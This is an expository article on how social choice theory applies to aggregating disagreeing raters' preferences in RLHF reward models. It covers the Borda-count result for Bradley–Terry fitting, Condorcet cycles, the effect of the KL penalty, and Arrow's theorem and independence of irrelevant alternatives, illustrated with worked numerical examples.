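# Social choice theory and the aggregation of rater preferences in reward models

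## What is being aggregated when many raters train one reward model?

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group whose members want different things can reach a single decision. Its modern form dates from the 1950s, when Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. The theory is usually applied to elections, but since about 2023 computer scientists, mathematicians and philosophers have also applied it to the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train these systems partly on the judgments of raters, people who compare possible answers and pick the better one. Raters often disagree, but the company ends up with one scoring function, the reward model, and usually one chatbot for all its users, so some step in between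 has to settle the disagreement.

After its initial training on internet text, a language model only continues the text it is given. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is now one of several methods used to turn it into an assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides current practice into fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the result. RLHF is the dominant method for the second, which covers style, tone and other preferences that are hard to quantify. Developers ask people about these preferences because no program can check them.

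### From a rater's choice to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is old by now but remains a standard description of the pipeline. It describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers on which GPT-3 was fine-tuned. Then, for each of some 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt x, the preferred response y⁺ and the less preferred response y⁻.

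The reward model is a function r(x, y) that gives every prompt and response one number. To fit such numbers to people's choices one needs an assumption about how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a rater prefers y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the odds are even. If they differ by 1, the rater chooses the response with the higher reward about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, about 95% of the time.

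Training then looks for the rewards under which the recorded choices are most probable. In practice this means minimising a loss summed over all the comparisons in the dataset:

L = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))).

A comparison adds almost nothing to the sum if the reward model places y⁺ far ahead, and it adds more the further the model places y⁺ behind. Suppose 100 raters judge a single pair, considered alone, and 60 choose the first response. The 60 terms that push the gap between the two rewards up balance the 40 that push it down when σ(gap) = 0.6, which is a gap of about 0.41. (If all 100 had chosen the first response, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew without limit, which is why theoretical work usually adds a small penalty on large rewards.) The formula doesn't include the rater's identity, so 60 choices by 60 people enter the sum exactly as 60 choices by one person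 would.

In the last step the language model becomes what reinforcement learning calls a policy, π(y | x), a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training raises the quantity

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model π_ref, which is the model produced by the first fine-tuning. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. Without it, the policy tends to find responses that score well but that people would not rate as highly, because the reward model only approximates people's judgments.

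The strength of the penalty β greatly affects how much of the raters' disagreement remains in the policy's responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives the ideal solution, in which the trained policy produces each response with probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If the reference model produced both responses in the pair that split the raters 60–40 equally often, the trained policy gives the first response 60% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.1. The raters' opinions are the same in both cases, but with β = 0.1 users hardly ever see the response that 40 of the 100 raters preferred.

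Some developers skip the separate reward model. The best-known way to do this is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the comparisons. DPO uses the same logistic loss, so it raises the same question about what happens to a split vote.

### Noise or disagreement

The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, even though they had been screened and given written instructions and a shared chat room for hard cases. Two raters would therefore choose differently on more than a quarter of comparisons.

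On one reading, all raters are trying to detect the same true quality, and they sometimes miss it because they are tired, hurried or careless. A 60–40 split then shows that two responses are close in quality. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that RLHF methods assume a single ground-truth reward that people's choices reflect up to noise. Recent work still makes this assumption. *ABC-Align* (2026), for instance, simulates raters by drawing one true reward function and adding random error to each comparison, enough to make about 30% of pairs ambiguous, and treats the result as a realistic level of rater disagreement. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) observes that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement, and models that disagreement as label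 noise whose rate varies with the prompt. But one would also expect people with different values to disagree more on ambiguous prompts, so the observation fits either reading.

The other reading is that the raters know what they prefer and would choose the same way again, but prefer different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) formalises this by letting a person's utility u(y, z) depend on the response y and on a hidden context z, which is anything that affects the choice but never reaches the reward model. The most obvious such factor is the rater's identity, because developers pool the comparisons anonymously. The data then show only an average over z. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell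 Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. No rater makes a mistake, but training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users gain a little, while the poorer students lose information they rely on to work out how to pay for college.

If splits between raters are noise, more raters and better-trained raters will bring the scores closer to the truth. Real disagreement needs a different remedy, because more raters will only measure the split more precisely.

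The comparisons alone are not enough to tell whether individual raters are inconsistent or whether they disagree with each other. If 60 out of 100 choices favour the first response, they could come from a hundred people who each choose it with probability 0.6, or from sixty who always choose it and forty who never do. Both cases give the same loss and the same fitted reward gap. Asking everyone a second time would distinguish them, since each person would change their answer 48% of the time in the first case and never in the second. But most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater, to limit costs, so the data do not even show where two raters would have differed.

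Real datasets presumably contain both. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, notes that the standard model assumes one preference mechanism for all raters, although raters vary in expertise, attention and values. A common fix gives each rater a reliability parameter, which helps with differences in attention but does little for differences in values. The parameter only scales a reward gap that all raters are still assumed to share, so a careful rater with an unpopular ranking looks unreliable. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about raters' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreement. It recovered the truth better than traditional aggregation did, but on synthetic data, where the researchers had built in the disagreement themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine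 Preferences* (2026) adds a third possibility, that some choices express no preference at all.

Which reading is right also depends on what the raters are there to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about some fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, so that their decisions bind the designers. InstructGPT fits the first role fairly well, because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they favoured job candidates who agreed with them. In that role a dissenting rater is wrong by definition, so averaging away the dissent wrongs no one. Averaging is also mostly harmless on questions of fact, where many fairly reliable judges can outvote individual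 errors. But if the raters are there to show what a community thinks, the 60–40 split is itself the finding. If they hold authority, the designers owe them a justification for whatever rule turns the split into a decision.

Treating disagreement between raters as noise is correct for some tasks, but it causes problems when a pipeline does this for every task by default. Coyne observes that instructions often don't specify whose standard raters should apply. The InstructGPT raters, for example, had to judge whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without being told whether to use the company's standard, their own or the community's.

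Fitting a reward model amounts to a collective choice only where the raters' disagreement is real. A fitted score can be accurate or inaccurate when there is a truth to find, but otherwise it expresses a decision about whose preference prevails. Halpern and colleagues argue that the choice of training loss settles that decision before anyone looks at the result. According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, it does so by a known voting rule, the Borda count. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had already written that no one can train a system to match everyone's preferences at once, and that the average rater's preference may be the wrong target for text that mainly affects a minority.

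### The vocabulary of voting

We can describe the problem as an election in which raters are the voters and responses are the candidates. A preference profile is the full list of the voters' rankings. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes social choice functions, which pick one winner from a profile, from social welfare functions, which return a complete ranking. A reward model is closer to a social welfare function, but it also gives each response a numerical score.

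In a hypothetical case, someone asks a chatbot how to pick the lock on a front door. Response A answers in full, response B answers with warnings, and response C refuses. A majority of the raters want the information and find warnings a nuisance. The rest think instructions without warnings are the worst response the chatbot could give.

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
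|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A (full answer) | B (answer with warnings) | C (refusal) |
| 40% | B (answer with warnings) | C (refusal) | A (full answer) |

In head-to-head contests under this profile, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 100 to 0 because every rater prefers the answer with warnings to the refusal. The majority margin of a contest is the winning side's share of raters minus the losing side's, so the margins are 20, 20 and 100 percentage points. A is the Condorcet winner, meaning the response that a majority prefers to each of the others, one at a time.

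Not every profile has one. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three candidates. Four voters rank them X, Y, Z; four rank them X, Z, Y; nine Y, Z, X; four Z, X, Y; and two Z, Y, X. X beats Y by 12 to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8. These majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. No reward model can reproduce the loop, because it scores each candidate with a number, and if X scores above Y and Y above Z, then X scores above Z. Any ranking must therefore contradict at least one of the majorities, and reasonable rules differ on which. Conitzer and colleagues applied three well-known voting rules to these ballots and got three different rankings, each with a different candidate on top.

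### Where the comparison with elections is loose

The translation is useful but inexact. Dai and Fleisig (2024) compare the two problems in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* and find that the two differ in nearly every component.

An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, but in RLHF a language model generates them, and the supply is practically unlimited. A, B and C are three samples, and another draw might have produced a fourth response that everyone liked better. It is also unclear what should count as a candidate. Dai and Fleisig treat each pair of prompt and response as one, because the reward model has to score all pairs on a common scale, whereas Halpern and colleagues mostly fix a prompt and compare the responses to it. Conitzer and colleagues also consider treating probability distributions over responses as candidates.

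The comparison data is also sparse. Each rater sees only a few responses, and few raters see any given response, whereas theorems about voting often assume that every voter ranks every candidate. The people who compared A with B may not resemble those who compared B with C. Developers therefore never observe the table above.

A reward model also has a different purpose from an election, because it has to score responses that nobody has judged rather than just choose a winner. Halpern and colleagues note that it must generalise to new responses, to new prompts, and from the sampled raters to a wider population. Ouyang and colleagues provide some evidence on the last of these. They divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and those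 of the held-out group with 69.6%. The drop is small, but all five groups came from one screened team, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, so the test provides little evidence about generalisation to the public at large.

Dai and Fleisig conclude that preference modelling contains two problems, generalising from the preferences one has and deciding how to combine them, and that RLHF research has worked almost entirely on the first. They also show that voting theory must be partly reworked before it can help with the second. A requirement such as "a candidate whom a majority ranks first must win" has no clear meaning if the output is a set of scores. Other conditions can be adapted, but this sometimes changes what they require. Their version of the Condorcet condition depends on whether raters prefer one response by a large enough amount on average, not on how many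 prefer it, so a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones.

Finally, users interact with the policy rather than the reward model, and Halpern and colleagues stress that a reward model with good aggregation properties need not produce a policy that has them. The difference can also benefit the raters, because a policy is a distribution and can give different answers on different occasions, whereas an election for a single office has to disappoint somebody. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may even be unfair. Standard training allows some variation in answers, but how much depends on β, which the developers set without asking the raters.

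## Which voting rule does standard reward learning apply?

Under ideal conditions, a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the choices of raters who disagree ranks the responses by their Borda count. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed this rule for elections in the 18th century. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it, and the candidate with the most points wins. With three candidates, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none.

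In the lock-picking example, the full answer A gets two points from 60% of the raters and nothing from the other 40%, for an average of 1.2 points per rater. The answer with warnings, B, gets one point from the 60% and two from the 40%, for an average of 1.4. The refusal, C, averages 0.4. So B wins under Borda's rule, although 60% of the raters prefer A to B and A is the Condorcet winner.

Borda's points come from full rankings, which a reward model never sees, but head-to-head comparisons contain the same information. A voter's points for a candidate are just the number of rivals it beats on that voter's ballot. Dividing by the number of rivals therefore gives the candidate's average win rate:

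- A wins 60% of the time against B and 60% against C, an average of 0.6.
- B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 0.7.
- C wins 40% against A and 0% against B, an average of 0.2.

Adding up each candidate's majority margins also gives the same order. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* shows that this version differs from the points version only by a rescaling.

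Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that reward learning follows this order. In their theorem, p(y, z) is the share of raters who prefer response y to response z, whatever the hidden context behind their choices, and BC(y) is the average of p(y, z) over the responses z. If the rewards r minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, then r(y) > r(y′) exactly when BC(y) > BC(y′). The theorem covers only the order of the rewards, not their sizes. It applies to raters with different values because it doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model to describe accurately how people choose.

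### Why the fit matches average win rates

The proof is short, and the version in the survey by Halpern and colleagues needs only calculus. Take one pair of responses, y and z, and let t = r(y) − r(z) be the gap between their rewards. A share p of the raters prefers y and a share 1 − p prefers z, so the average loss on this pair is

−p · log σ(t) − (1 − p) · log σ(−t).

The derivative of this expression with respect to t is σ(t) − p, the predicted share of wins for y minus the observed share. If the model predicts too few wins for y, the derivative is negative, and training lowers the loss by raising r(y).

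The reward r(y) appears in every pair that includes y. At the minimum of the total loss, nudging r(y) up or down brings no improvement, so the derivatives for all those pairs sum to zero:

Σ [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z)] = 0, with the sum running over all other responses z.

Each response's predicted average win rate must therefore equal its observed one. The model can be wrong about every pair as long as the errors for each response cancel out. Sports statisticians use the same equation. *Prediction and Evaluation in College Hockey using the Bradley-Terry-Zermelo Model* (2020) fits team strengths by making each team's predicted number of wins equal its actual number.

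It remains to get from win rates to rewards. Imagine that each response also faces a copy of itself and wins half the time, which adds the same half win to everybody's total. All responses now face the same set of opponents, so one function gives the predicted win rate of any response with reward t:

f(t) = the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z.

The logistic function σ is strictly increasing, so f is too. One response therefore has a higher predicted win rate than another exactly when it has a higher reward. Since predicted and observed win rates agree, ranking the responses by reward gives the Borda order.

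The equality of predicted and observed wins is specific to the logistic loss. If σ is instead the normal distribution function, another common choice, the errors enter the sum with unequal weights and the unweighted win rates need not match. The step from win rates to rewards works for any strictly increasing σ but can fail if σ has flat stretches. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) estimates σ from the data and allows flat stretches, so two items can have different scores and still be predicted to tie. The paper therefore recommends ranking items by their summed predicted win rates rather than by their scores.

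### The fit for the lock-picking question

Only differences between rewards affect the loss, so one reward can be set freely. With C at 0, the conditions for A and B become

σ(r(A) − r(B)) + σ(r(A)) = 1.2
σ(r(B) − r(A)) + σ(r(B)) = 1.4.

The right-hand sides are the observed win rates of A and B, summed over two opponents. The solution is a reward of about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B, which gives these predictions:

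| Contest | Raters who prefer the first response | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that B beats A about 58% of the time, although 60% of the raters prefer A to B. It also overestimates how often A beats C, and the two errors cancel in A's total wins. All three pairwise predictions are off by about 18 percentage points.

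More data or longer training would not remove these errors, because no three reward values can reproduce the raters' choices. A does equally well against B and against C, so the Bradley–Terry model would have to give B and C the same reward, but every rater prefers B to C. The fit compromises by averaging over opponents.

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested the lock-picking profile on a real language model, with blue as A, red as B and green as C. They asked for a favourite colour and simulated a population in which three in five people rank blue first, red second and green third, while the other two in five rank red first, green second and blue third. They drew 2,048 comparisons, fitted a reward model to them and trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, against it. The trained model answered "red" with probability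 close to 1. When they removed green from the options and repeated the training, the model almost always answered "blue".

The test shows that the theorem can predict what a neural network learns, at least with one prompt and three one-word responses. The theorem's assumptions hold much less well in ordinary training data, which has thousands of prompts and compares each response only a handful of times.

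### What the proof assumes

The theorem assumes unlimited data, so that the observed win rates are those of the whole population of raters. With a finite sample, the same proof applies to the sample's win rates, which may rank the responses differently. Suppose ten randomly drawn raters judge each of the three pairs in the example. On average, B wins 14 of its 20 comparisons and A wins 12. But by chance, A wins more comparisons than B in about 24% of such samples, and they tie in another 10%. InstructGPT's raters mostly judged each pair once, so a reward model trained on such data has to rely on comparisons from similar prompts and responses.

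Borrowing conflicts with another of the proof's assumptions, that each response's reward r(y) can be changed while all other rewards stay fixed. In a neural network, rewards depend on shared parameters, so a change that raises one response's reward usually changes many others. The win-rate equation then may not hold for every response, and the fitted order can differ from the Borda order.

The proof also needs a fixed distribution of compared pairs, because f can serve as a common measure only if every response is compared against the same mix of alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that every pair is equally likely. Halpern and colleagues allow any distribution over responses, as long as the two responses in each pair are drawn from it independently. A response's Borda count is then its win rate against a random draw from that distribution, so it depends on how often each of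 the other responses is sampled. In the example, A would overtake B if refusals made up less than a fifth of the sampled responses.

Finally, the loss must have a minimum, which it lacks when, for example, everyone ranks A above B above C. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) gives the standard condition for a finite and unique fit: the comparisons must form a strongly connected graph. This means the responses can't be split into two groups such that no member of one ever beats a member of the other. The lock-picking profile meets this condition because B always beats C, C sometimes beats A, and A sometimes beats B, which forms a cycle through all three.

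For profiles that fail the condition, Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the square of each reward. This adds a term λ · r(y) to the sum in the win-rate equation, where λ is the strength of the penalty. Predicted wins no longer exactly equal observed wins, but the extra term also rises with r(y), so the rewards still follow the Borda order. The college hockey paper does something similar by giving each team some fictitious games against an average opponent, half won and half lost.

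### From tournaments to chatbots

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry model in 1929 as a way to rate players in chess tournaments. According to *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022), his paper contains both the model and the iterative procedure that people used for decades to fit it. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the model, which is now named after them, in 1952 (*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, 2023).

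The win-rate equation long seemed unremarkable because it is what one would expect in a tournament. If every player meets every other equally often, one can rank them by counting wins, and a sensible model should give the same ranking. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* treats this agreement as a familiar result. The model is more useful when the schedule is uneven, because counting wins then favours players with weak opponents.

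The paper on the existence of estimates attributes the equation between observed and expected wins to a 1979 paper by Stephen Fienberg, whereas Halpern and colleagues trace it to Zermelo, then to Bradley and Terry, Lester Ford's 1957 work and two later restatements. They note that all of these authors assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the outcomes. Under that assumption, each player has a true strength, and ranking by wins recovers the order of the strengths. The question of whose preference prevails does not arise, because who plays better is a matter of fact.

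Voting theorists took up the method around 2008. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting* (2008) applies Zermelo's procedure to ballots and notes that it has good properties even if its probabilistic assumptions fail. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010) also use the procedure, after a projection step that adjusts the pairwise scores so that the final ratings respect a Condorcet-style majority principle. Zermelo's procedure alone does not respect that principle, as the lock-picking profile shows. Processing the comparisons before the fit can therefore change the voting rule. For example, some developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair, which according to Halpern and colleagues yields the Copeland rule instead of Borda's.

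Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009) stated the theorem in nearly its present form in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, again according to the survey. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite a related 2014 result by Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal. The finding that a Bradley–Terry fit can produce a Borda ranking therefore predates their 2023 paper. They contributed the hidden-context model, which lets the win rates come from people who want different things, and the observation that RLHF developers apply a voting rule whenever they pool such people's comparisons. The claim is now common in the field. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, use it as a leading example of a loss function that also acts as an aggregation rule, though in their table they write only that RLHF "resembles" rules such as Borda's. That weaker wording seems right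 for deployed systems, given the assumptions in the proof.

### Compromise or blandness

Borda count averages each response's position across the raters' rankings, so it favors broadly acceptable responses. B wins the lock-picking election because every rater ranks it first or second, while 40% of raters rank A last. A would overtake B only if the larger group grew to more than two-thirds of the raters.

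Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a small simulation in which a polarising response loses under this rule. The responses were numbers a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility was a. From 0.8 upwards, it was either 2a or 0 with equal probability, depending on a hidden variable. Since the average of 2a and 0 is a, the expected utility is a across the whole range, and the best response on average is a = 1.

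A hand calculation shows that the Borda count behaves differently. A response just below 0.8 beats nearly all the other safe responses and beats the risky ones half the time, for a win rate of about 0.9. When the hidden variable is favourable, a response at exactly 0.8 beats all the safe responses, which make up 80% of the range, but loses to the other risky ones, so its win rate is 0.8. When the variable is unfavourable, it loses to the safe responses and ties with the risky ones, since they are all worth 0. Counting a tie as half a win, its win rate is then 0.1, and the average over the two cases is 0.45. Even at a = 1 the average is only 0.55, the same as for a safe response at a = 0.45. The researchers' model learned rewards that were close to the Borda count and departed from expected utility. The simulation is artificial, with a single dimension and a sudden jump at 0.8, but it tests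 a reward model trained with the usual loss on a case where the two standards conflict.

Whether this is desirable depends on how much one values compromise. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as the response to which no group of raters strongly objects. They also report the classic complaint that Borda favours responses with wide but lukewarm approval over ones that some people love and others hate. The effect can be large when there are many responses. Suppose there are 100, and 55% of raters put one of them first while the other 45% put it last. Averaged across raters, that response beats 55% of its rivals. A response that everyone ranks 40th beats about 61% of its rivals, so it gets the higher reward even though no rater ranks it in the top third. Developers may well want an answer that everyone can accept for a question about medication or a neighbours' dispute, but probably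 not for a poem or a joke.

A defender of Borda can reply that it takes some account of how strongly raters feel, which majority voting does not. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin argues that a good voting rule should be able to respond to strength of preference, and that rankings contain some evidence of it. In the lock-picking profile, the 60% who prefer A to B rank the two next to each other. The 40% who prefer B to A put the refusal in between, which suggests that they care more about the difference. Borda gives A one point over B for each rater in the majority, and B two points over A for each rater in the minority. Per 100 raters, A gains 60 points and B gains 80.

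This evidence is indirect, however, because the number of responses between A and B depends on what the language model generated. Without the refusal, the minority would have lost its second point even though its feelings about A were the same. With only two responses, Borda count is the same as majority voting and misses strength of feeling altogether. In the college-admissions example, the few students who badly need to hear about the Pell Grant therefore lose. Borda count protects a minority with strong objections only if there are other responses to show how far down the minority's ranking the majority's favourite falls.

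Borda and Condorcet disagreed about this in the 18th century, and the argument continues. The American mathematician Donald Saari has defended Borda count in detail, and *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* responds with a defence of majority rule. A developer who uses the standard loss adopts Borda count by default.

### How policy training magnifies reward gaps

How often the trained policy produces A, B or C depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order, since the ideal policy weights each response's reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β). If the reference model produces the three lock-picking responses equally often, the fitted rewards lead to these policies:

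| Penalty strength β | A (full answer) | B (answer with warnings) | C (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 73% | under 1% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 95% | under 0.1% |

The reward gap between A and B is only about 0.3, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 58 to 42. With β = 0.1, the policy produces B about 21 times as often as A. A reader of its answers would conclude that the raters overwhelmingly favoured warnings, although most of them would have preferred none.

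The final probabilities also depend on the reference model. Halpern and colleagues point out that the Borda order governs how much training multiplies each response's original probability, so the final probabilities can follow a different order. Suppose the reference model gives the full answer 80% of the time and the other two 10% each. With β = 1, the trained policy still gives the full answer 83% of the time. B's share grows by a larger factor, but only from 10% to 14%. With β = 0.1, the rewards have more influence, and B reaches 73%. Direct preference optimisation has the same ideal solution, because it applies the Bradley–Terry loss to these ratios between the trained and the original probabilities.

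A small β amplifies small errors in the rewards in the same way. An error of 0.1 in the gap between two responses changes the odds between them by a factor of about 1.1 with β = 1, 2.7 with β = 0.1, and almost 150 with β = 0.02. Maura-Rivero and colleagues saw an extreme case when they simulated a Condorcet cycle, in which a third of the population held each of three rankings of colours. Every colour wins exactly half of its comparisons, so all three have the same Borda count and should get the same reward. The trained model answered "green" every time. They attribute this to randomness in training, which leaves one colour with a slightly higher reward, and the policy then settles on that colour.

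A stronger penalty would have kept the answers more varied. But Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that it does so by keeping the policy close to the pretrained model, whose tendencies come from its training text and which no rater was asked to approve.

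## Does Arrow's theorem rule out a fair single reward model?

A developer who dislikes how Borda count settles the lock-picking question might look for a rule without its drawbacks. Arrow's theorem limits that search. It concerns procedures that turn individual rankings into one collective ranking, and it shows that five reasonable-looking conditions on such a procedure can't all hold. For a reward model, they are:

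| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Training gives a result for every possible preference profile. |
| Ranking | The result orders all the responses without loops. |
| Unanimity | If every rater prefers X to Y, X gets a higher reward than Y. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) | Which of X and Y gets the higher reward depends only on how each rater orders X and Y. |
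| No dictator | No rater's preferences fix the order of the rewards regardless of what the others prefer. |

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are at least three responses and a finite number of raters greater than one. A reward model always meets the ranking condition because it scores responses with numbers, which have an order. It must therefore fail at least one of the other four.

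### How the proof works

In the standard proof, a group of raters is decisive for X over Y if X gets the higher reward whenever everyone in the group prefers X to Y, whatever the other raters think. Unanimity makes the group of all raters decisive for every pair. The proof then shows that every decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step eventually leaves a single decisive rater, who is a dictator.

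The first step is to show that a group of raters with power over one pair has power over every pair. Suppose X scores above Y whenever everyone in the group prefers X and everyone else prefers Y. Consider a profile in which the group ranks X, Y, Z, while everyone else puts Y first and ranks X and Z in either order. X scores above Y by assumption, and Y scores above Z because all raters prefer Y to Z, so X scores above Z. The other raters' order of X and Z was arbitrary, and by IIA only preferences between X and Z can affect how this pair is ranked. The group is therefore decisive for X over Z, meaning that X scores above Z in every profile where everyone in the group prefers X to Z. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs.

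To shrink a decisive group, split it into two parts, P and Q, and consider this profile:

| Raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| P | X, Y, Z |
| Q | Y, Z, X |
| Everyone else | Z, X, Y |

P and Q both prefer Y to Z, so Y scores above Z. If X also scores above Z, the scores follow P's preference even though everybody else prefers Z to X. If X doesn't score above Z, it scores below Y, which follows Q's preference even though everybody else prefers X to Y. In either case, the preliminary result makes that smaller group decisive for every pair.

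The rankings in this table produce a Condorcet cycle when the three groups are equally large. Because majority rule on each pair can produce such cycles, it fails the second condition, though it meets all the others. A reward model has to meet that condition, so it must break the cycle by going against the majority on at least one pair.

### What Bradley–Terry training gives up

Under the ideal conditions of the Borda theorem, Bradley–Terry training violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) but satisfies Arrow's other conditions. With a small penalty on large rewards, it produces rewards for any set of rater rankings. If every rater prefers X to Y, each gives X more Borda points than Y, so X ranks higher. No single rater determines the ranking regardless of the others' preferences.

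The lock-picking profile shows the failure. If the raters compare only the full answer A and the answer with warnings B, the 60–40 split gives A a fitted reward about 0.41 above B's. When the comparisons also include the refusal C, B's fitted reward is about 0.31 above A's, even though no rater has changed their preference between A and B.

Strictly, Arrow's condition compares two profiles over the same list of responses, whereas removing C changes the list. But the same reversal can occur with all three responses kept. Suppose the 40% who rank B, C, A move the full answer above the refusal and rank B, A, C instead. The split between A and B is still 60–40, but A now averages 1.6 Borda points and B 1.4, so A gets the higher reward. The minority has reversed the order of A and B by changing only how it ranks A against the refusal.

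### Two conditions called IIA

The psychologist Duncan Luce gave the same name to a different condition, and papers on RLHF use both conditions. Luce's condition holds if the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever other options are available.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, criticise reward learning for assuming Luce's condition. In their example, three messages guess a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so when only "dog" and "cat" are available, each gets half the choices. Adding "feline" should split only the cat lovers' choices, leaving "dog" with a half and "cat" and "feline" with a quarter each. Luce's condition instead keeps "dog" and "cat" equally likely, so each of the three messages gets a third.

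The mistake matters when raters choose from longer lists. Xu and colleagues used the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, with short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. They assumed that a large majority of raters prefer the informative kind. The reward model gave GPT-4's answers higher scores when it was trained on pairs with one answer of each kind, but gave GPT-3.5's answers higher scores when it was trained on lists with three GPT-4 answers and one from GPT-3.5. This happens because the three informative answers split the majority's choices. If 70% of raters want an informative answer and pick at random among the three, each of those gets about 23% of the choices, while the short answer gets 30%.

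The Bradley–Terry model meets Luce's condition by construction, because the odds between two responses depend only on their own rewards. Yet fitting the model to people who disagree violates Arrow's condition. Both can be true because Luce's condition describes how a population chooses from different lists, while Arrow's restricts how a rule may react to different profiles. The conditions are still connected, because if the raters' win rates followed a Bradley–Terry model, the fitted gap between A and B would be the same with or without C. The order of A and B flips in the lock-picking example because no set of rewards fits the raters' choices. Xu and colleagues add that the flaw is not pronounced in standard training on pairs, so their criticism applies mainly to longer lists and some other training algorithms.

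### Mishra's impossibility claim

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concludes that RLHF cannot align one AI system with everyone's values while respecting democratic norms. Mishra gives two arguments, one based on Arrow's theorem and the other on a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen.

The Arrow argument treats reward learning as a voting rule. Any rule that satisfies unanimity, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and transitivity gives all authority to a single rater. Mishra infers that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model while treating all raters equally, and recommends that they disclose the rule they use, for example in the model's documentation.

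The recommendation is sensible, but it doesn't need Arrow's theorem. Two developers could hire the same raters, apply different rules and end up with different models, so an auditor has to know the rule. Many rules, including Borda count, treat every rater the same, so the theorem doesn't show that democratic rules are impossible. It shows that each of these rules lacks some other property, usually IIA. The theorem's no-dictator condition is also too weak to test whether a rule is democratic. As Mishra points out, a rule that gave all the power to two raters could satisfy it.

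Sen's 1970 theorem concerns individual rights. It drops IIA and transitivity and requires only a best option. It keeps unanimity and the unrestricted domain, and adds minimal liberalism. Under this condition, at least two people must each have one pair of options, differing only in a matter private to that person, between which their own preference decides the choice. Sen proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions.

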